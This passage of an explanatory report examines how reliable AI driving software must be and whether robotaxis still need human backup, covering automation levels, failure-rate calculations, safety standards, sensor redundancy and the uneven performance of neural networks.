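# How reliable an AI driver must be, and whether driverless cars still need human backup

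## The argument for human backup and the terms it uses

A driverless car operates on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat and nobody supervising it from inside. Its computers use signals from cameras and other sensors to identify other road users, choose a path, and steer, brake and accelerate. Much of this software consists of neural networks, programs that engineers train on very large numbers of examples instead of writing out the rules by hand. Chatbots also use neural networks. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and engineers, regulators and critics still disagree about how much such cars need people.

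By December 2026 driverless cars are in daily commercial use in parts of the United States, mostly as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. Alphabet's company Waymo runs the largest service, in 15 US cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. News reports usually put its fleet at about 4,000 cars, but a November recall of the whole fleet covered 4,488 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). In California alone Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Robotaxis from Tesla, its main American rival, some of them built without a steering wheel or pedals, have driven more than 10 million miles, compared with more than 200 million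 for Waymo. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether Tesla's total includes miles with a human supervisor. In mid-November Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles and Waymo had 1,321, but a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders (Teslarati, *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026).

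### Three premises and a conclusion

The case for keeping humans in reserve runs like this:

1. A car can do grave harm at any moment of a trip, so its driver, human or machine, must be reliable at all times.
2. Large neural networks remain uneven. They do very well on some tasks and badly on others that look no harder.
3. A driver with weak spots needs someone to cover them.

Therefore driverless cars will need human backup for some years.

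In *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, published in Scientific American in 2024, Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on transport automation for more than 50 years, compared driving software with language models, the programs behind chatbots. An error in driving software endangers the passengers and everyone else on the road, so he wants it to meet much higher standards of accuracy and dependability than a chatbot on a phone.

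Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, connected this demand to the way neural networks behave. Researchers usually grade a network by its average performance over test questions, whereas a car's worst-case performance has to match that of human drivers. Vance used this difference to explain why self-driving cars seemed stuck while software for language and images advanced quickly. Self-driving cars no longer seem stuck, given the fleets of 2026, but the distinction between average and worst-case performance still holds. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a car may handle a given piece of road well in the morning and poorly in the afternoon, possibly because the angle of the sun has changed. A chatbot's answer can likewise change when a user reorders the words of a question.

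A fair reading of "reliable at all times" is that serious failures must be rare in every kind of situation the car meets, so a good average over easy miles does not make up for a bad record at, say, roadworks. It cannot mean "never fails", because human drivers fail too, although rarely enough that millions of hours of driving separate one fatal crash from the next. Not every error is a serious failure. Readers who replied to Vance objected that drivers can correct most of their wrong decisions with the next one, and that a person who sees something puzzling ahead simply slows down. On that view, reliability should be measured by how often an error goes uncorrected until it is too late, which is a much easier standard to meet than getting every perception right.

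The argument is loosest where it moves from the software's weak spots to the need for human backup. People and neural networks tend to make different mistakes, as another of Vance's readers remarked, which is a reason to pair them, since each might catch what the other misses. But a company can also cover a weak spot by keeping the car out of situations that the software handles badly, or by building the car to stop by itself when something goes wrong. Whether those measures suffice depends on how quickly a mistake turns into a crash.

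### How much harm a car can do, and how fast

A moving car's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed (E = ½mv²). An 1,800 kg car, close to two US tons, has about 160 kilojoules at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and about 760 kilojoules at 65 mph (29 metres per second), so slightly more than doubling the speed increases the energy nearly fivefold. The car would gain 160 kilojoules by falling 9 metres, roughly from the top of a three-storey building, and 760 kilojoules by falling 43 metres.

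A human backup also has only a second or two to rescue a car from a mistake at 65 mph. At that speed the car covers 29 metres each second. Firm braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, stops it in about four seconds and 60 metres. Each second of delay before braking adds another 29 metres, about half the braking distance.

The danger varies during a trip, however. A car stopped at the kerb has no kinetic energy, so nobody needs to react quickly. If the software can stop the car in a sensible place before a problem becomes a collision, the result is a delay that a person can deal with over the phone. Stopping in a live traffic lane is less safe, because the vehicles coming up behind still have all their kinetic energy.

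### Who must act when the system cannot

Engineers sort driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle and aerospace industries, defines them in full in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Levels 0 and 1, a human does most or all of the driving. From Level 2 upwards, the levels are easiest to understand by asking who must act when the system cannot.

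| Level | What the system does | Who must act when it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial) | Steers and controls speed together | The human driver, at once, having watched the road throughout |
| 3 (conditional) | Does all the driving, under limited conditions | A human who may stop watching the road but must respond to a request to take over |
| 4 (high) | Does all the driving, under limited conditions | The system itself |
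| 5 (full) | Does all the driving, wherever a typically skilled human could drive | The system itself |

Tesla's driver-assistance package in China is a Level 2 system, so the person at the wheel must keep their hands on it, stay attentive and bear full responsibility, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). At Level 3, that person may look away. SAE International compares the attention required to noticing a ringing telephone, which people can do without listening for it. After asking the person to take over, the system must keep driving for at least several seconds, and a car at 65 mph covers 145 metres in five seconds. At Level 4, the person may be asleep. If a motorway feature reaches the end of the motorway and nobody takes the wheel, the car must stop safely by itself.

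Anyone who holds that a human must always be ready to take over is in effect denying that Level 4 is good enough yet. The label is not evidence either way, because manufacturers assign the level according to what they intend the system to do, and SAE International warns that no set of tests can conclusively verify it. "Level 4" specifies who is supposed to act in a crisis but does not measure how well the system will do so.

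Four terms from the standard recur in the debate. An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that together can do all the driving on a sustained basis, so the term covers only Levels 3 to 5. Waymo's driverless system qualifies, but adaptive cruise control does not, because it only keeps a gap to the car ahead while the driver does the rest.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work: places, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. Tesla's robotaxi area in Austin, for example, covered roughly 20 square miles when public rides began in June 2025 and, by Teslarati's account, 690 in December 2026. A domain can also shrink. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after its cars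 had entered active construction zones, and that the company then stopped freeway driving across the country. Both companies' services have boundaries, which rules out Level 5. Redrawing the domain is the most direct way to deal with an AI driver that handles some conditions better than others, since the company can exclude whatever its software does badly. It works less well for problems that appear without warning inside the domain, such as roadworks.

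*Fallback* is the response when the system fails or leaves its domain. If a Level 3 car in a motorway traffic jam comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle, it alerts its owner, who performs the fallback by taking the wheel and steering around the wreckage. A Level 4 car must perform the fallback itself. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, and a system may have one without the other. The argument for human backup therefore has a gap, because software that drives unevenly could still be acceptable if it reliably noticed trouble and stopped.

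A *minimal risk condition* is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. A car whose computer has failed reaches this state if it pulls onto the shoulder and stops with its hazard lights flashing. Stopping in its own lane also meets the definition, even though the car may block an ambulance there. The risk is "minimal" only compared with driving on, so the stop may still be unsafe.

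This scheme works only if the car detects the problem. If it does not, a Level 3 car will not ask the human to take over, and a Level 4 car will not stop. For example, a car whose software mistakes a closed lane for an open one may keep driving with no sign that anything is wrong.

### Four kinds of human backup

Human backup means any person on whom the operation relies when the automated driving system cannot cope. That person can be one of four:

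- Someone in the driver's seat. In a Level 3 car this is the owner. In a test car or an early taxi service it is a safety driver, whose job is to watch the system and take over. Tesla's ride service in California still has one in every car, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026), and the state therefore regulates it like a limousine company.
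- A remote driver, who steers, brakes and accelerates the car from a distance over a wireless link.
- A remote adviser, who sends information or advice while the system keeps control of the steering and brakes. The usual name for this is remote assistance. In one of SAE International's examples a car stops for an object in its lane, and a distant human looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.
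- A crew that travels to a stranded car to move or recover it.

News reports often use "teleoperation" for both remote driving and remote assistance. SAE International avoids the word because writers use it inconsistently. The difference between remote driving and remote assistance affects a system's level of automation. A car that relies on a remote human to take over the driving in an emergency is Level 3, even if its front seat is empty. A car that receives remote advice but can always reach a safe stop unaided can still be Level 4.

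The four also differ in which mistakes they can catch. Someone in the driver's seat who is watching the road can in principle grab the wheel when the software fails to detect a problem, though whether people stay alert enough to do so has to be tested by experiment. A remote driver could do the same only by watching one car continuously, and would react later because of the wireless link. During a half-second delay at 65 mph, the car travels about 15 metres. A remote adviser normally comes in only after the system has detected a difficulty and sent a request, so advice doesn't protect against errors the software has missed. Advice can also introduce an error, for example if the adviser wrongly judges the bag to be empty. The crew arrives long after the car has stopped, too late to catch a driving mistake.

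So the premise that harm can happen at any moment, taken alone, supports having a person in the driver's seat and perhaps a remote driver, but it gives little reason to have the adviser or the crew. Those two are useful because a car that stops whenever it is unsure will sometimes get stuck, and somebody has to get it moving or clear the road.

Critics have not always distinguished between these cases. A 2023 commentary in Communications of the ACM argued that no truly self-driving cars existed, because each one on public roads had either a safety driver on board or a human who could help remotely. Three years later, thousands of cars run with the driver's seat empty, so the objection about safety drivers no longer applies to the largest fleet. The objection about remote help has held up better. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, counts remote operators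 among the things Waymo needs to grow. An empty driver's seat shows that a company has judged the safety driver unnecessary, but whether it is right depends on how often the car fails and what failure rate is acceptable.

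## How rarely a driver may fail

AI drivers are usually compared with human drivers, who very rarely kill anyone per mile driven. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 36,640 people died in US road crashes in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). That is one death per 91 million miles, a distance that would take someone driving 10,000 miles a year about 9,000 years to cover.

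This rate is an average, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose an automated driving system spends 99% of its miles on easy roads, where it causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and 1% at roadworks, where it causes 50. Its overall rate is 0.995, slightly better than the American average, yet it is a hundred times as dangerous at roadworks as elsewhere. An engineer who checked only the overall rate would release this car. Judging it by its "worst-case performance", which in this debate means checking each kind of road separately, would lead the engineer to keep it away from roadworks.

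Small test sets also hide rare failures in neural networks. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the best networks get about 99.9% right. As Alyssa Vance pointed out in *Humans are very reliable agents*, the test set has only 10,000 images, a few of them ambiguous. A test of that size can't detect an error that happens once in a million images.

### Counting the nines

Vance tried to estimate how much less reliable neural networks are than human drivers. At one death per 100 million miles, and assuming a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one decision in 10 billion is fatal, which is a reliability of 99.99999999%. (Vance's post prints one nine too many.) For comparison, Vance cited a text-generating model from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that reached about 99.997%. It failed about three times in 100,000, which is 300,000 times the human rate.

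The reliability figure depends heavily on the assumption of 100 decisions per mile, which several readers attacked. At the same death rate, one decision per mile gives a reliability of 99.999999%, and 10,000 decisions per mile gives 99.9999999999%. Counting camera frames instead gives another figure. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) puts the German death rate at one per 250 million kilometres. At 100 km/h and 20 frames a second, a camera would record 180 billion frames over that distance, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so they are hardly separate chances to fail.

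The objection that drivers correct most of their errors also changes the calculation. The rate of fatal errors is the rate of all errors, times the share that go uncorrected, times the share of uncorrected errors that are fatal. If, as a hypothetical example, one error in 10,000 went uncorrected and one uncorrected error in 100 were fatal, a driver could get one decision in 10,000 wrong and still match the human record. With these made-up figures, 99.997% accuracy would be more than enough.

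Human drivers are as reliable as they are partly because highway and vehicle designers have spent a century making crashes easier to avoid and less deadly, as one of Vance's readers noted. Another reader said that in tests, drivers who steered with a joystick were more precise than those with a wheel but crashed more, because it was easier to give an extreme input by accident. Forgiving roads help automated cars too, but only with the mistakes that road designers had in mind. A wide shoulder protects a car that drifts, for example, but not a pedestrian whom the car has failed to detect.

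The objections invalidate the number of nines per decision and any direct comparison between a network's test score and a driver's safety record. The death rate per mile is still valid because it needs no assumption about decisions, and average scores on small tests still reveal little about rare failures. Vance called the figures rough estimates and noted that driving systems combine several models in a larger framework, so the whole car's failure rate is the one that matters.

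Safety engineers avoid the arbitrary count by counting dangerous situations. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one of their simplified examples, a stopped vehicle juts into the lane. A car meets this about once in 50 hours of driving. If it fails to react it always crashes, and one such crash in ten is fatal. The engineers allow this hazard one death per billion hours, and can then work out how often the car may fail to react:

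0.02 encounters per hour × p × 1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, so p = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The car is allowed to miss one such vehicle in two million. The engineers estimate that a tree will fall between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times in a billion hours, and they accept that risk without any safety measure. Automatic lane changes would need a failure rate that looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so the engineers advise leaving the feature out. Engineers thus treat "reliable at all times" as a limit on total risk, which they divide among situations according to how often each arises and how badly it can end.

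### Human rates in engineering units

Engineers usually state failure rates per hour. At an average of 30 mph, the American road death rate is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one death in about three million hours of driving. At 60 mph, the hourly rate is twice as high.

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of car electronics, sets hardware targets in the same unit. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the target for its strictest grade is 10 FIT (failures per billion hours), which equals 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. The two grades below it each allow ten times as many failures.

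The strictest target is therefore about 33 times lower than the human death rate at 30 mph. The human rate counts deaths from every kind of crash, while the target covers only random hardware faults, such as a failed chip, that violate one particular safety goal. Meeting the target therefore does not show that a car is 33 times safer than a person. Many such faults would hurt nobody, but a car has many safety goals, and the risks add up. More importantly, the target leaves out errors in the software's judgement, such as when its network mistakes a closed lane for an open one even though the hardware is working perfectly.

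There is no comparable number for software. Werling and colleagues note that engineers have no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically. The standards instead prescribe working methods, and require more rigorous ones where a failure would be more dangerous.

The rate for human drivers also varies by place and year. NHTSA publishes it by state and year, and Gottschalk and colleagues give German figures for 2019, which this report converts to miles.

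| Human drivers | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles per death |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, 2025 | 1.59 | 63 million |
| United States, 2021 | 1.38 | 72 million |
| United States, 2025 | 1.10 | 91 million |
| Germany, 2019 | 0.64 | 155 million |
| Rhode Island, 2025 | 0.47 | 213 million |
| German motorways, 2019 | 0.18 | 565 million |

A car that matched the average driver in New Mexico would be more than three times as deadly as the average driver in Rhode Island. The benchmark also changes over time. A system that equalled the American drivers of 2021 would be 25% deadlier than those of 2025. The death rate for the first half of 2026 was lower still, at 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). But American death rates tend to rise in the second half of the year, so 2025 is the better yardstick for now.

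### What the safety standards cover

ISO 26262, an international standard (ISO, 2018), covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. It excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. Engineers grade each hazard by how often the situation arises, how severe the injuries could be, and whether the driver or other road users could still prevent the crash. These grades determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), of which D is the strictest. ISO has marked the current 2018 edition for revision.

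Oddly, this exclusion means that if a car's specification never mentions potholes, a car that hits one at full speed is behaving as specified, and ISO 26262 calls for no safety measure. Werling and colleagues see a deeper problem in the standard's assumption that engineers will remove every error they find. No perception system detects every pedestrian within 50 metres and locates each one to within a metre, and debugging will not produce one that does.

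ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's perception or decision-making isn't good enough for the situation. It applies when low sun blinds a working camera, whereas ISO 26262 covers a camera with a cracked lens. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) place hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262 and interference from the surroundings under ISO 21448, and note that combined faults often involve both.

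ISO 21448 mostly covers the uneven performance of neural networks. Under that standard, engineers start from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and derive a required performance for each component. Werling and colleagues criticize it for being vague about how to do this for Level 3 and above, where the answer matters most. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), a third standard, the American UL 4600, requires developers to identify and document hazards, as ISO 26262 does.

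An attentive driver makes all this much easier. For a lane-keeping assistant, BMW's engineers need only one very reliable mechanism, a limit on how hard the system can turn the wheel, because the driver can correct a gentler drift. They suggest that one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours might then be acceptable. At 60 mph, that is one every 60,000 miles, a rate that field tests can confirm. Without an attentive driver, every component that detects or reacts to danger has to be far more reliable, and it is no longer workable to keep the two ISO standards separate. This is the best engineering argument for having a person in the driver's seat, provided that the person is paying attention.

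### Why stopping is not always safe

A system is *fail-safe* if a failure leaves it in a harmless state. It is *fail-operational* if it keeps working after a failure, perhaps with reduced ability. Adaptive cruise control can be fail-safe by switching off, because the driver is still driving.

A driverless car's driving system cannot just switch off when something fails, because nobody is at the wheel to take over. A car at 65 mph needs about four seconds of working brakes and steering to stop in its lane, and longer to reach the shoulder. Even a car that can only respond to a fault by stopping must therefore be fail-operational until it has stopped, meaning that it still has some way to sense, steer and brake despite the fault.

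BMW's engineers say that in heavy rain the car may slow down, prompt the driver to take over, or stop. In their traffic-jam example, the car stops in its current lane if the driver ignores the prompt. That is reasonable in a jam, where the vehicles behind are also slow, but much riskier on a clear motorway. On a railway crossing, stopping would be worse than driving on. To choose a safe place to stop, the car must detect what is around it, but the fault that made it stop may be in the sensors it needs for this.

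Stopping for no reason is dangerous too. Werling and colleagues require a car both to avoid collisions and to avoid unnecessary hard braking, and the two requirements conflict. A car that brakes at the faintest sign of a pedestrian will miss very few pedestrians, but the car behind may run into it. So a car can't rely only on stopping whenever it is uncertain, and engineers look for ways to reduce its uncertainty.

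### Two channels and their shared causes

The standard way to get a very low failure rate from imperfect parts is redundancy. Suppose that two separate channels, say a camera and a radar each with its own software, both miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, and that the car brakes if either detects it. If the failures are independent, both channels miss the obstacle with probability

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

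or once in 100 million encounters. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power fault. The pair then fails with a probability of about

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

or once in a million. A shared cause behind one failure in a hundred has made the pair a hundred times worse. Making each channel ten times more reliable would now improve the pair only tenfold. With independent channels it would improve the pair a hundredfold.

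How engineers combine the sensors therefore matters as much as how many they fit. The usual design merges camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a single picture of the surroundings. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that the sensors in such a car overlap but are not independent, because the merged picture relies on all of them. Mud on the camera lens or a metal plate that interferes with the radar may spoil the whole picture. The alternative is to build two subsystems that can each drive the car safely alone.

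That is hard to achieve, because sensors do different jobs. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research on "incomplete" redundancy, in which each sensor preserves only part of the information the car needs. Radar can confirm that a vehicle is ahead, but it can't read a red light if the camera fails.

BMW's engineers use three channels and a vote. In an example from Werling and colleagues, the car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors detect one, so a single false alarm can't cause an emergency stop and a single miss can't prevent one. Over 1,000 encounters the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 trials might still fail in the next thousand, so the engineers estimate the three failure probabilities slightly higher, at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The vote goes wrong when two or more sensors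 miss:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

That is about one pedestrian in 90,000. The engineers would need roughly 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the complete car. Redundancy cuts testing a hundredfold, which is a large part of its appeal because proving a low failure rate on the road takes so many miles. But the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently.

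### Whether perception networks fail independently

Gottschalk and colleagues tested that assumption for neural networks. They express the dependence between two networks as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. If each network fails with a small probability p, both fail with a probability of about ρp + p². The table applies this formula to the two channels above, with p = 10⁻⁴.

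| Correlation between failures | Both channels fail once in | Gain over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 10,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 100-fold |
| 0.25 | 40,000 | 4-fold |
| 0.6 | 17,000 | 1.7-fold |

They then trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs. Pairs that shared their training data had correlations between 0.71 and 0.74. Changing the network design or starting values made almost no difference. Using separate training data lowered the correlation most, but only to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. Penalising the networks during training for making the same mistakes could bring the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

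Different views of the same object worked better, with an average correlation of about 0.25 when each of five networks saw a three-dimensional digit from its own angle. Of these experiments, this one is the most like a car with several kinds of sensor, but it is still very different from one, and the researchers warn that their findings don't carry over directly to camera, lidar and radar. The networks were also small and got between 9% and 34% of the letters and photographs wrong. Many of the images they got wrong were probably just hard to read. It isn't known whether the rare failures of much better networks would overlap as much.

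Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) reported a more realistic test in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same recorded street scenes and noted which objects each one found. Within 10 metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would have missed the same 2.9% of objects. They actually missed the same 5.2%, nearly twice as many, which is a correlation of about 0.16. Beyond 50 metres, the correlation rose to about 0.5.

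These miss rates are far too high to describe a working robotaxi. The detectors are research models that judge each moment separately, whereas a car can follow an object over many frames and so has several chances to notice it. Some of the overlap is also unavoidable, since a child behind a parked van is invisible to both sensors. That is hardly reassuring, though, because hidden pedestrians are among the cases where a second sensor would be most valuable.

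The sensors did complement each other on some types of object. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. A second kind of sensor therefore helps, but much less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. If a correlation of 0.16 also held for rare failures, adding the second sensor would cut misses to about a sixth.

BMW trains its three channels on separate data to make simultaneous failures less likely, which fits what Gottschalk and colleagues found. But they also calculate that showing two networks are independent enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Redundancy can also be lost unnoticed. According to Possenti and colleagues, software that merges several sensors can mask a degraded one without identifying it, so the car needs separate fault detection to detect when it is running on fewer channels than its designers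 planned.

### What counts as safe enough

This report has so far used human drivers as the benchmark without specifying which ones. People who write about driverless cars use at least four standards.

*The average driver.* Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held that approving a system is justifiable only if it can be expected to have a "positive risk balance", meaning less harm than human drivers cause. BMW's engineers adopted a stricter version, in which the system's injury rate at each level of severity, multiplied by a safety factor greater than one, must stay below the human rate. The engineers exclude collisions that other road users cause and the system could not have prevented.

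The argument for this standard is that a car that passes it reduces deaths, and that more people would die if it were held back for something better. The standard also uses numbers that governments already collect. One objection is that it is an average, so the car that is terrible at roadworks would pass. Another is that the car may not replace an average driver. A reader of *Humans are very reliable agents* argued that a robotaxi should be compared first with taxi drivers, who are probably sober. If cheap rides also keep drunk or tired people from driving, the fair comparison shifts back towards worse drivers. The comparison should also match the roads, so a company that confines its cars to motorways has to beat motorway drivers, whose death rate in Germany is less than a third of the national rate.

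*The sober and attentive driver.* In 2024, 30% of US traffic deaths involved an alcohol-impaired driver, according to the National Safety Council in Land Line's *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend* (2026). Many people would give a machine little credit for driving better than a drunk person. A passenger who would never drive drunk gains no safety from a robotaxi that is only slightly safer than an average that includes drunk drivers.

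By a crude estimate, the stricter standard is about 2.4 times as demanding as the average, well short of the tenfold improvement that one extra nine would require. The 2024 death rate was 1.19 per 100 million miles. Removing the 30% of deaths that involved drunk drivers leaves 0.83, and removing another 29% in which speeding was a factor, as if the two groups never overlapped, leaves 0.49. This ignores the miles that drunk and speeding drivers covered, and it still counts deaths involving tired or distracted drivers. Nobody records how many miles people drive while sober, rested and attentive, so any such benchmark depends on assumptions that a company can choose in its own favour.

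Gottschalk and colleagues assume that the public expects a much larger margin, with machines failing 10 to 100 times less often than people, though they admit they have no deeper justification for the figure. Even if automated cars failed 100 times less often, they would kill about 30 people a year in Germany, where lightning kills about four.

The UK's 2024 Act on automated vehicles uses the standard of a "careful and competent" driver. This standard describes conduct, so an investigator can apply it to a single incident by asking, for example, whether a careful and competent person would have slowed down there. It suits the worst-case concern better than a death rate does, because a good record on easy roads doesn't excuse a bad mistake at roadworks. It is also a familiar way to judge people. But it gives engineers no failure rate to design for, and it fits machines awkwardly, because they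 make some mistakes that no careful person would make and avoid others that careful people make regularly. Applying it strictly to each incident could keep a car off the road even if the car would save many lives overall.

ISO 26262 defines safety as the *absence of unreasonable risk* from malfunctioning electronics, as *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains, and engineers often extend the phrase to the whole car. The advantage of this definition is that it applies to each hazard separately. If a cheap fix would stop a car from driving into roadworks, leaving the hazard in place is unreasonable even if the car is safer than human drivers overall. The weakness is that the definition sets no number for "unreasonable", so the company makes the first judgement about its own product. BMW's engineers therefore combine it with the positive risk balance,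 which caps the total risk, and they have to justify the share of that total given to each hazard.

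## Why neural networks perform unevenly

A neural network performs unevenly if it scores well on average but fails much more often in some kinds of situation, and people can't predict those situations from what they find hard themselves. The unpredictability causes much of the trouble. Human drivers crash more on ice than on dry roads, but everyone expects that and can slow down. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI models' weak spots as "local" and "opaque", meaning that each covers a small part of the work and a user can't easily tell where it begins.

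Researchers call this pattern jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring it against people. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. Jaggedness is the spread of the results across tasks, so a model that is equally bad at everything scores zero. In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above human experts in competition mathematics and 1.02 below the human average in visual puzzles, for a jaggedness of 1.5. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human benchmark in both, by 2.29 and 0.47, for a jaggedness of 0.91. The newer model was better and more even, but two tasks are far too few to establish a trend.

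### The newest general models

Large general models still performed unevenly through 2026. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the best model on a clock-reading test read only 50.1% of analogue clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nine of the 85 puzzles and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved three.

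OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of the 21 visual abilities in *HumanSightBench* (2026), but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max, a weaker model overall, at perceiving colours. Performance is also uneven in programming. On 14 of the roughly 100 software tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 differed by 40 points or more. Opus scored higher on eight of those tasks and Astra on six, so a user could not have used the overall ranking to pick the better model for a task.

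Some of the gaps are closing. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) found that all six leading models it tested did well at recognising, counting and reading things in pictures, and that several were competitive at understanding driving scenes, although visual reasoning lagged behind. The counting results were much worse in *HumanSightBench*. For 62% of its counting questions, all eight models tested before Astra failed on every attempt. The two tests use different pictures, and there is evidently no single answer to whether models can count.

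None of this measures driving. A robotaxi's software does one job in places its maker has chosen, so it should have fewer surprising gaps than a model that takes questions on everything. But it also has far less time to compute each response. For this reason, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested only models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Driving networks still share a training method with chatbots, and that method causes much of the unevenness.

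### Average error and the long tail

Engineers often train a driving network to imitate human drivers. For each recorded scene, the network produces a path, and an algorithm measures how far it lies from the one the human driver took. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the average error over all scenes. The basic procedure doesn't give more weight to scenes where a mistake could kill someone.

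If rare scenes make up 0.03% of the examples and the network's error on them is ten times its usual error, they contribute only about 0.3% of the total error. Eliminating these errors would improve the average only about as much as getting 0.3% better at ordinary driving. Engineers can give extra weight only to the rare scenes they have found.

The figure of 0.03% comes from Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which used fixed rules and a language model to search logs of 6,391,012 miles for unusual situations. The search found 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the miles searched. The situations include cyclists losing control, furniture on the road, and emergency vehicles blocking the way. They form the *long tail*, in which each kind of situation is rare but together they make up about one mile in 3,300. At that rate, Waymo's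 200 million driverless miles would include about 60,000 such miles. The true share could be higher, since a search finds only what its designers thought to look for.

Waymo's researchers published 4,021 of these scenes, each 20 seconds long, to test other people's driving models. They also showed that a model's average distance from the human driver's path is a poor measure of how well it drives. Trained raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A model's path received the score of the rated path it matched best, minus a penalty if it strayed from that path. Across 19 entries, the distance measure and the raters' scores agreed only loosely. One model ranked among the best on distance but well below most others on the raters' scores. If an unusual scene allows several sensible responses, a path halfway between two of them may be close to both but still lead to a collision.

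### How rare miles come to dominate

Imagine a driver that fails once per 10 million miles in ordinary conditions and once per 10,000 miles in unusual ones. If unusual miles are 0.1% of the total, the overall failure rate per mile is

0.999 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷

or one failure in 5 million miles. The two terms are almost equal, so a thousandth of the driving causes half the failures. If the same car moves to a city where 1% of miles are unusual, the rate becomes

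0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

or one failure in about 910,000 miles. That is 5.5 times as many failures from unchanged software, and unusual miles now cause 91% of them.

In the second city, making the car ten times better in unusual conditions would prevent 82% of its failures, compared with only 8% for the same improvement in ordinary driving. Testing in the first city could easily miss this problem. A million test miles there would include only 1,000 unusual ones, and the car would have roughly an 82% chance of completing the million miles without a failure, so a clean record would be little evidence of how it would perform in the second city.

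### New situations and misleading cues

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in a network's training data and those the car encounters on the road. Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and former safety adviser to NHTSA, pointed out in IEEE Spectrum that new kinds of scooter appear, traffic patterns change, and a fleet may move to a city with different buses. A network that was reliable at launch can therefore become less reliable if its maker stops updating it.

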